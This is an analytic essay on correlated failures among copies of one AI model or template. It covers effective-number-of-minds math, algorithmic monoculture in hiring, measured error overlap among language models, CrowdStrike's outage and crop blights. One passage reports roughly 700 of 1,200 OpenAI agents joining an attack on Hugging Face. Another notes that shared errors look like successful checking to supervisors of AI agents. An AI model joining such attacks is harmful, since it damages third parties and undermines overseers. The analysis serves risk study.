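Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. By Epoch's 2026 count, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

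AI companies keep their positions for longer than individual models do. Tully and colleagues describe Anthropic as leading the coding leaderboards for almost 18 months with successive models, and estimate its share of the coding market at 54%. Customers also keep using older models after better ones appear. On AI Ping, they went on calling Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen releases. Li and colleagues suggest that a customer that has tested its software thoroughly with one version has good reason to keep it. The mix of models in use therefore changes more slowly than the top of the index.

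Open-weight models limit what a leader can gain from being ahead, because customers who can accept slightly older abilities can run one without paying for anyone's training. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the leading models by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills, including six to seven months in cybersecurity (published in October 2026) and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (published in September). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the four-month average seven or eight months.

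The supply of open models also depends on companies continuing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra attributed Meta's free releases in 2024 partly to its late start, which left it no other way to matter in the market. But Meta released its Muse Spark model in 2026 without downloadable weights, as Xu and colleagues note. Tully and colleagues estimate that open-weight models had already fallen from 19% to 11% of company use in 2025, partly because Meta's Llama had stalled.

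So far the market has a handful of large suppliers who keep replacing their templates, and none has taken over the market. If better models were already helping one laboratory pull ahead of the rest, as Korinek and Vipra feared, leads at the top should be getting longer, but they are much shorter than GPT-4's was. Open models have gone from three months behind to four, which would fit that fear, but one month is a small change in a rough estimate.

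## What happens when every copy makes the same mistake?

A *correlated failure* happens when many minds fail at the same time from the same cause, as copies of a flawed template might. Humans have them too, for example when a generation of doctors learns from the same mistaken textbook. But those doctors have had different teachers and patients, so some of them will probably notice the mistake, which copies of a single doctor are much less likely to do.

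### How many independent minds a billion copies are worth

Suppose a homeowner asks *n* minds what her house would sell for and averages their answers. Each estimate is too high or too low. Let *V* be the variance of these errors, which is the average squared error, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two minds. When *r* is 0, knowing one mind's error doesn't help predict another's, and when *r* is 1, all the errors are the same.

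The variance of a sum is the sum of the *n* separate variances plus a term of *rV* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging divides this by *n*², so

variance of the average = *V*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent minds would have a variance of *V*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent minds that would be just as accurate:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

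This is the effective number of minds. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*r* and then barely moves.

| Minds asked | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 | 2 |

If each estimate is typically off by $10,000, the average of a billion estimates is still typically off by about $7,100 when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5, and by about $3,200 when *r* is 0.1. The average of a hundred independent estimates would typically be off by about $1,000. These figures concern only accuracy, and a billion copies still do a billion times as much work as one.

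Adding a different template helps far more than adding copies. Suppose *r* is 0.5 between copies of the same template and 0.1 between copies of different ones. Any number of copies of one template are then worth at most two independent minds. Splitting the copies evenly between two templates raises the limit to 3.3, and among five, to 5.6.

The value of *r* is hard to estimate. Exact copies given the same question in the same circumstances would nearly always make the same error, while copies with different jobs and instructions would do so less often. Agents from one source need not all act alike. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), written by one of the investigators, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers have estimated error correlations for current AI models, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*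 (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that the estimates depend heavily on which models are included and how much agreement one would expect from independent minds.

### Votes, checks and second opinions

Organisations often guard against mistakes by asking more than one person. To see how copying affects this safeguard, suppose every mind gets 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. Suppose also that all the minds give the same answer on a fraction *r* of the questions and answer independently on the rest. The correlation between any two minds' errors is then *r*.

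| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three minds is wrong | 2.8% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Majority of a billion minds is wrong | almost never | 1% | 5% |
| Author and one checker are both wrong | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% |
| Author and two checkers are all wrong | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Two minds agree, but on the wrong answer | 1.2% of agreements | 2.3% | 6.0% |

With independent minds, a second checker cuts the remaining errors by a factor of ten. At *r* = 0.5 it cuts them only from 5.5% to 5.1%, which hardly justifies adding it. The last row shows the effect of a second opinion. When two independent doctors give a patient the same diagnosis, the chance that it is wrong falls from 10% to about 1%, but if the doctors are copies with *r* = 0.5, it falls only to 6%.

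These figures assume that every mind gets some questions wrong and errs independently on the rest. If questions instead vary smoothly from easy to hard (following a beta distribution), a vote among a billion minds with *r* = 0.1 is wrong about 0.3% of the time, not 1%. The same correlation can give quite different results in a vote, so a company would need to know which questions its copies all get wrong.

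A company can't detect a shared mistake by looking only at whether its copies agree. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that, to anyone supervising AI agents, a shared error looks the same as successful checking. The agents all reach the same conclusion with high confidence, and none reports a problem. It suggests treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar or ambiguous case as a warning, and using different methods for some checks, such as human review or fixed rules. Disagreement between copies is still useful because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

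### When a better shared adviser makes everyone worse off

In these examples, buyers lose because they get less checking than they think they are paying for. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found another harm, which can arise even when nothing unusual happens and everyone understands the situation. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or buy a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate. Two human evaluators make independent errors, but two firms that buy from the vendor get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

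Suppose three applicants are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the error models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking becomes less likely by a fixed factor for each pair of applicants it puts in the wrong order. With a factor of 2 for humans and 2.2 for the algorithm, humans rank the best applicant above the second-best 67% of the time, and the algorithm does so 69% of the time. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over which firm chooses first.

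| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both buy it and each gets 61.9. Each would have got 62.1 if both had kept their human evaluators. When the firms share a list, the best applicant goes unhired whenever the algorithm ranks that person last, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate lists, the best applicant goes unhired only if both firms overlook that person, which happens 11.6% of the time.

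Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect if two conditions hold. One, "preference for the first position", applies when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best. The person at the top of either ranking must still be better, on average, than the person in second place on it. The firm that hires second then does better with a new, independent ranking than with the list its rival has just used. The other condition, "preference for weaker competition", is that the firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking and so left better people behind.

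Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold with three applicants when evaluators see each applicant's true value plus random noise from a normal or Laplace distribution. But Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with Laplace noise and 15 applicants where a firm does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate independent one. In the Plackett-Luce model, which is also standard, a firm does equally well with either list.

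The algorithm's advantage over humans also has to fall within a narrow range. In the example above, both firms choose the algorithm and end up worse off only if its factor is between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, at least one firm has reason to keep a human evaluator some of the time. Above it, sharing the algorithm leaves both firms better off. Individually sensible choices can therefore add up to a bad result, but this effect gives no reason to avoid a template that is much better than the alternatives.

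The loss is also small in most of the worked examples. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms where each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. They left open how large the loss could be. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answered this for any number of firms and algorithms in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They prove that firms acting in their own interest together get at least half of the best possible total. The proof assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one.

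If there is no limit to how badly rankings can break the assumption about order, the possible loss is also unlimited. This matters for template monoculture because the guarantee of half is weakest in the case people worry about most, a template with a hidden prejudice, which would be wrong about certain people more often than right.

Averages over firms also don't show what happens to individual applicants. Suppose each firm wrongly rejects a certain kind of good applicant one time in five. If five firms judge independently, such an applicant has about a 0.03% chance of being wrongly rejected by all of them. If all five use the same template and it treats the application the same way each time, the chance is 20%. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this pattern "outcome homogenization" and warns that it could shut the same people out everywhere.

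### One template or five

Suppose each template has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that will one day stop all its copies from working properly. One country runs on a single template, and another divides the same work equally among five templates whose faults are independent. On average, 1% of the workforce will fail in both countries, but the failures are distributed very differently.

| What counts as a disaster | One template | Five templates |
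|---|---|---|
| Any template fails | 1% | 4.9% |
| At least two-fifths of the work stops | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three-fifths stops | 1% | 0.001% |
| All of it stops | 1% | one in ten billion |

Using several templates helps if the country can get by with most of its workers. If the copies are nurses and four templates can cover for the fifth, hospitals face a 4.9% chance of a bad month, which is far better than a 1% chance of having no nurses. Variety hurts if one failure is enough to cause the disaster. If the copies guard the recipe for a dangerous virus, and the hidden fault is that a certain flattering message persuades them to reveal it, five templates give a thief five chances to find a guard who can be persuaded. The country would face about a fifth of the risk with one template, preferably the one with the best test results.

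If the damage is proportional to the number of copies that fail, variety doesn't change its average. Variety still makes the outcome more predictable, which helps anyone who has to plan for it.

The figure of one in ten billion depends almost entirely on the faults being independent. Suppose a tenth of each template's 1% risk comes from something all five have in common, such as the same mistaken training data. The chance that all five fail together is then about 0.1%, which is ten million times higher than before, though still ten times lower than the risk of relying on one template.

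*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains why mistakes caused by shared training data are hard to fix. Suppose that one person in 10,000 belongs to a group whose members a model can recognise as qualified only if its training data includes one of them. A random sample of 10,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. Five models trained on such a sample could all reject the same qualified people, and retraining them on it wouldn't help, because it contains no example of the group. A sample five times as large would reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

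Other errors come from the random choices that a training program makes, such as its starting point. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for training methods with a certain kind of stability, repeated training on the same data makes the chance that all the models are wrong about a given case shrink exponentially with the number of models. A company could therefore get some useful variety without collecting new data, but this would not protect it against errors caused by gaps in the data it has.

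### What happened in software

Computer security researchers debated this problem more than twenty years ago. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited a figure that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of consumer operating-system software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, had recently spread through huge numbers of Windows machines. They spread so fast partly because the next computer was likely to run the same software.

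Geer and colleagues distinguish between keeping spares and diversifying. A spare computer protects a business against a random fault such as a broken disk, because the spare is unlikely to break on the same day. It doesn't protect against a worm that can infect both computers. They proposed that no operating system should run more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft published the paper, but the distinction doesn't depend on who published it.

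A critic quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* replied that virus writers attack whatever is popular, so alternatives to Windows would become targets as they grew. He pointed out that Apple's users had many virus problems in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10%. This is a fair objection to the claim that diversity would reduce the number of attacks. But Geer and colleagues worried mostly about how far one attack could spread, and a worm written for Windows stops when it reaches a machine that runs something else.

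Microsoft later added some artificial variety. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports its plan to build "code-scrambling diversity" into Windows Vista. This puts parts of the system in different places in memory on different machines, so an attack that works on one will often fail on another. It costs much less than maintaining several operating systems. But it doesn't make ordinary programming mistakes any less common, and one of those caused the best-known recent failure.

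At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike updated the rules its software uses to detect attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), Windows computers that were online in the next 78 minutes and received the update crashed, while Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services, and TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes halted airlines and disruption to healthcare and government agencies. Copies of one template could likewise do a small share of all work and still be dangerous if that share included the work of most hospitals or power stations.

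CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a small mistake. A type of rule introduced that February was defined as having 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because every test, and every rule of that type sent to customers before July, accepted any value for the 21st input. Then a rule sent in July required a particular value. The software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and because it ran in the innermost part of Windows, the whole computer crashed. A separate program that checked rules before release was built on the same wrong assumption of 21 inputs, so it didn't catch the mistake.

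### Better tests and repairs that reach everyone

Identical copies have an advantage in testing. If a fault occurs once in a million hours of work, one worker would take over a century to encounter it, while a million copies would probably do so within hours. Everyone who uses the template then benefits from the discovery. If the same work were split among five templates, each would get about a fifth of the experience and perhaps a fifth of the testing budget.

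Suppose that spending the whole testing budget on one template reduces its chance of a hidden fault from 1% to 0.2%. Where any failure is a disaster, the single template is much safer, because the chance that at least one of five less thoroughly tested templates fails is 4.9%. But the chance that at least two of the five fail is only 0.1%, so using five is still safer where the others can cover for one that fails.

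Even heavy use tests a template only in the circumstances its copies meet. CrowdStrike's faulty code ran on customers' machines for months without trouble because none of the rules it received used the 21st input. A billion copies of a lawyer might handle contracts well for years and then all misread the first contracts written under a new law. If a fault is harmful but hard to recognise, such as a slight prejudice against some applicants, the copies could repeat it for years without anyone noticing.

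Copying should make a known fault easier to fix, since the owner can correct the template once and distribute the result, but in software distribution can be slow. The Slammer worm struck six months after the release of a patch that would have stopped it. Geer and colleagues explain that ordinary users often don't understand patches, while operators of critical systems are reluctant to install them without long tests because a patch may cause new problems. In 2003, Microsoft was issuing mandatory patches about every six days.

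CrowdStrike reacted far more quickly and withdrew the bad update within 78 minutes. But CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) notes that some computers kept crashing and couldn't stay online long enough to receive the correction, so their owners had to use a workaround. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the failure. (The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week.)

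AI models would often be easier to fix. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights, and every new session will use the new version. It can't replace weights that other people have downloaded, and some customers prefer to keep an old version. Hanson's ems would be harder to fix than either, because correcting the template does nothing for copies already running, and replacing them would lose what they had learned.

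A rapid repair can also cause the next failure. CrowdStrike sent its rules to all customers at once to protect them from new attacks as soon as possible, so the fault reached them just as quickly. Since the incident, the company has sent each new rule to a small group of machines first and watched what happens before sending it to a larger group. Customers can also choose when and where to receive updates. The same procedure would work for templates. Some copies would run the new version for a while and the others the old one, so a fault in the new version would stop only part of the workforce. This would not protect against a fault that both versions had inherited.

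## How alike are the errors and ideas of today's AI models?

The calculations about shared mistakes used made-up correlations, but researchers have begun to measure the real ones for language models. Two sessions of the same model should make very similar mistakes. A company that pays for one model from OpenAI and another from Google hopes that each will catch the other's mistakes. Measurements so far suggest that they often won't, though how much of this comes from a real similarity between the models is disputed.

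### The same wrong answers

Much of this work goes back to Bommasani and colleagues' idea of outcome homogenization, where every system fails the same people. A natural measure compares the number of people whom every system fails with the number expected if the systems erred independently. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, independent errors would lead both to refuse the same 1%, so an actual figure of 5% would mean that something links their mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues also studied a possible cause, that systems built from the same components tend to fail on the same cases.

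In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models make the same mistakes. They used models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. They left out right answers because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right, which would have made accurate models look like copies.

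When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random wrong picks would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random wrong picks.

Models from the same company agreed more, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, sharing a base architecture (the underlying design of the network) added nearly 8 points. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the maker. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy raises predicted agreement only from 40%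 to 45%. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get variety by using several of the best models, because their mistakes match most.

These figures compare different models, so they don't show how often two copies of one model make the same mistake. Two unusual pairs on Helm give some idea. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, probably builds on the text-only Llama 3.1 70B, and when both were wrong they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between these two, so a customer might have used one to check the other without realizing that the check was almost useless.

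### How much agreement to expect

The figure of one third for random picks assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting, which they rarely are. If three-quarters of all mistakes went to one option and the rest split evenly between the others, two test-takers with nothing in common would pick the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the average on Helm.

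Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that allows for this. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the chance of a right answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong option counts as a difficult one. They counted only the remaining agreement as monoculture. Most of the correlations that earlier methods had found shrank sharply, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

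But researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the shared failing will be counted as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, but the correlation among those models reappeared as they added models from other makers. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

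When Jo and colleagues allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard fell into two groups. The groups roughly matched the models' makers and families, not strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues therefore think that some real monoculture exists on that leaderboard, but they leave the matter open for Helm.

Which baseline to use depends on the decision. Someone who wants a second model to check the first should look at raw agreement, because a mistake both models make gets through whatever caused it. Someone deciding whether to replace a varied human staff with models should adjust for question difficulty, because people also struggle with hard questions. Neither leaderboard records how often two people would have given the same wrong answer, so neither can settle the second decision.

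### Forecasts

Forecasting has no menu of wrong options. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and later see who was right. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Each gave a probability, and Spiro counted its error as that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The models might have seen some outcomes in training, but removing the 154 most suspicious questions left the correlation at 0.78. By the formula for the effective number of minds, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro puts it at 1.3.)

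Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from an earlier paper that used different questions. The comparison is unreliable because errors in forecasting yes-or-no events are correlated even when the forecasters share nothing. Suppose that half the questions turn out yes, and that two people who know nothing write down random probabilities, typically 20 percentage points away from 50%. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, because each outcome pushes both errors in the same direction. A correlation of 0.77 therefore can't show that the models think alike unless human forecasters' errors are much less correlated on the same questions.

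Another of Spiro's results doesn't have this problem. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias. The bias probably comes from the human writing that all three learned from. Among questions that closed before ChatGPT's release, the models were most biased on largely the same topics as Metaculus forecasters. But that comparison covers only five topics, and the pattern reversed for later questions.

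### Rivers of time

Requests such as "write a slogan" have no right answer, so researchers measure how similar the answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times per model. They used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a similarity score, where 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction and a score near 0 means that the texts have little in common.

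Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers matched word for word, such as the motto two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote for a social media page about success and wealth, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases. In Jiang and colleagues' main example, 1,250 metaphors about time formed two groups on a chart, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

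Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked these claims. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) They then labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of these, and weaving in only 3.3%.

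One idea was dominant and the others were rare, so the models look more alike on this request than they would if their answers had split into two groups of similar size. But Schaeffer and colleagues also tried eleven other subjects, including love, food and the Internet, and by most of their measures of overall similarity, time was among the least varied of the twelve.

The similarity scores are weaker evidence than the count of rivers. A score of 0.8 looks very high next to the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which Jiang and colleagues give as a guide to the scale but say are not a matched baseline. However, any two answers to the same request will share a subject, a length and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. They separated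 the ideas in two ways, by grouping the embeddings and by having a language model read the answers, so some entries below are ranges.

| Pairs of answers | Middle score | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| To different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, from the same model (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 61% |

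Jiang and colleagues found the 61% using a setting meant to make answers more varied, and it is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. That excess is mostly evidence about copies of one model, because the 61% compares answers from the same model. The averages for different models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is about what different ideas reach anyway. The better evidence for models from different makers is that 43 of them together produced a river nine times out of ten.

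Jiang and colleagues also counted how many models contributed to the 50 most similar answers to each request, and found about eight. If every model had a distinct style, all 50 would come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if the models were indistinguishable, about 22 would appear. Eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that a model's answers still resemble each other more than they resemble other models' answers.

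Some of the sameness also depends on how people ask. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. By one measure, that wording nearly tripled the spread across all the answers. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%. But the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. Still, a company can add such instructions without retraining the model, so a lack of variety in ordinary use doesn't prove that the template lacks it.

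Neither paper has a human baseline. The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that language models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other far more than people's answers did. On balance, the claim that models produce the same obvious ideas holds up, at least for some requests, but the claims that they have only a couple of ideas or that only new training could help do not hold up.

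### Everyone picks the same winner

Similar judgments can do harm even if none of them is a mistake, because many buyers may want the same thing at once. Kim and colleagues tested this with hiring. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and supposed that several firms, all advertising the same job, would each interview their top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms judged independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used the different models, about 20% got none, which is what five or six independent firms would produce. If all the firms used copies of one model that scored each résumé the same way every time, 75% would get none. Variety among makers therefore helped these applicants a great deal, though far less than the number of models would suggest. (Some of the rejected applicants may not have suited the job.)

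Kim and colleagues then simulated a market where each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Judged by people's own ratings of the applicants, firms hired best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random, but their better judgment outweighed the loss of variety. Among the arrangements that used AI, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, which reduced variety without improving judgment. However, applicants who found jobs under the shared model ended up at firms they liked better, because an applicant who impressed one firm impressed all of them and could choose.

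In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a market in which 50 AI agents, each acting for a company with goods to move, chose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. The agents had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability, and saw each firm's price, rating, size and specialty. When the agents were built on OpenAI's GPT, between 14 and 37 of the 50 made the same firm their first choice on the first day, depending on the run. The three most popular firms received 79% of first choices on average.

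Agents built on different models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, also favoured the same trucking firm when given the same options. In the example that Ezaki and colleagues describe, this firm was the cheapest of the highly reliable ones, so the agents may have been right to choose it, and a human manager might well have done the same. But it didn't have enough trucks for everyone.

The market partly corrected itself as the most popular firm turned customers away and raised its price, and agents tried cheaper firms that had no ratings yet. After a month, the top three firms' share of recent first choices had fallen to a little under half, compared with 18% if agents chose at random. But the average price shippers paid nearly doubled in the process. Dividing the agents among the three AI makers' models lowered the final share only from 46% to 41%, which could be chance. Showing the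 agents how much room each trucking firm had left that day cut the share to 29% and doubled the shippers' gains.

Ezaki and colleagues call the first-day crowding an upper bound, because all 50 agents used the same prompt and real companies would write their own. Models from different makers also differed more than their shared favourite suggests. When every agent could see all 20 trucking firms, the top three firms ended with 51% of first choices in markets of Gemini agents and 43% in markets of GPT agents. In markets of Claude agents, the top three's share stayed between 25% and 31% however many firms the agents saw.

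### Would emulations be as alike?

All these measurements concern language models, and emulations of different people might differ more. Spiro suggests that models from rival companies make similar errors because they learn from much of the same public text, go through similar training on human feedback, and share a basic design. Two scanned people would share the basic design of a human brain, but they would have had different parents, jobs and friends, and each would have read a different, tiny part of what a language model reads. If Spiro's figure of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters is roughly right for other work, a few emulations of different people would catch each other's errors better than the same number of language models would.

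The way employers chose the originals could reduce this advantage. A thousand people picked for the same ability and the same willingness to be copied would probably have more similar educations and temperaments than a thousand picked at random.

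## What do cloned species and single-variety crops show?

Nobody has watched a large population of copied minds for decades, but farmers have grown huge populations of nearly identical plants for more than a century, and some of these crops failed almost everywhere at once. Biologists have also studied why so few lineages of animals that reproduce by cloning survive for long.

### Corn with one shared part

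To make hybrid corn seed, companies grow two inbred lines side by side and let one pollinate the other. They used to pay workers to pull the tassels, which hold the male flowers, off the second line so that it couldn't pollinate itself. In the 1940s breeders discovered a type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, that kept corn plants from making working pollen. Plants inherit it from their mothers. This Texas cytoplasm made removing the tassels by hand unnecessary, and by 1970 it was in an estimated 85 to 90% of American corn, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*.

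The crop didn't look like a monoculture, because companies bred their hybrids from many different inbred lines. But the plant pathologist Art Hooker saw the problem in the spring of 1970. In a passage quoted in AgWeb's *When the Corn Died*, he warned that the cytoplasm of the American crop was "essentially uniform" and that most of the crop was vulnerable to the same disease.

That disease was southern corn leaf blight, a fungus that had done little harm in the United States before. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, reports that scientists discovered a new strain in the Philippines in 1961, and that it appeared in the American Corn Belt in 1969. The new strain was unusually destructive to plants with Texas cytoplasm. In 1970 it spread through Florida and other southeastern states from late February to June, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Some farmers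 lost nearly everything, and Bauer estimates that the harvest fell about 700 million bushels, or 15%, short of a forecast of 4.8 billion, though drought caused part of the shortfall.

Scientists identified the cause while the epidemic was still spreading. The remedy was to go back to ordinary cytoplasm and pull tassels again, but companies first had to grow enough seed. According to Jerald Pataky of the University of Illinois, the solution was in place two years later. Some resistant seed was available in 1971, and more of it went to the areas that had suffered most, but Bauer mostly credits the weather for getting farmers through that year. A warm, dry spring let them plant early, and a cool, dry late summer slowed the fungus. By late August, infection was slight or mild on about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage and severe on only about 5%. The 1971 yield was the highest on record.

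*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful improvement, and that textbooks are wrong to call it a grievous error by breeders. This is fair to the breeders, who chose Texas cytoplasm to save labour and didn't know about its weakness. But it isn't very reassuring about templates, since employers wouldn't know about a template's hidden faults either.

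Something similar had already happened to oats. *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens* describes how breeders introduced a gene called *Pc-2*, and a related fungus then caused an epidemic of a disease called Victoria blight. Breeders had wanted the gene to protect oats from a different disease, crown rust. Similarly, a safety feature shared by every copy of a mind could also be a weakness in all of them.

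The corn epidemic also shows that counting varieties can mislead. There were many corn hybrids in 1970, but the part that made them vulnerable to the disease was nearly the same in all of them. AI models from different companies could have the same problem if they share training data or software.

### Bananas and potatoes

Edible bananas are seedless, so growers start each plant from a piece of an older one, and every plant of a variety is a clone. Exporters in Central America settled on a variety called Gros Michel, whose large bunches and thick skins survived long voyages. *New Geographical Insights of the Latest Expansion of Fusarium oxysporum f.sp. cubense* dates the first recognised losses there to 1890. Panama disease caused them, through a soil fungus that blocks the vessels that carry water through the plant. Companies kept moving to new land but brought the fungus along on infected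 planting material. According to *Worse Comes to Worst*, Gros Michel had collapsed completely by the 1960s.

The replacement was the Cavendish banana, which resisted that strain of the fungus. Botanical gardens in Britain had kept Cavendish plants as interesting specimens, and the United Fruit Company had some in a collection in Honduras. Recovery took about seventy years and relied on plants that people had kept for other reasons.

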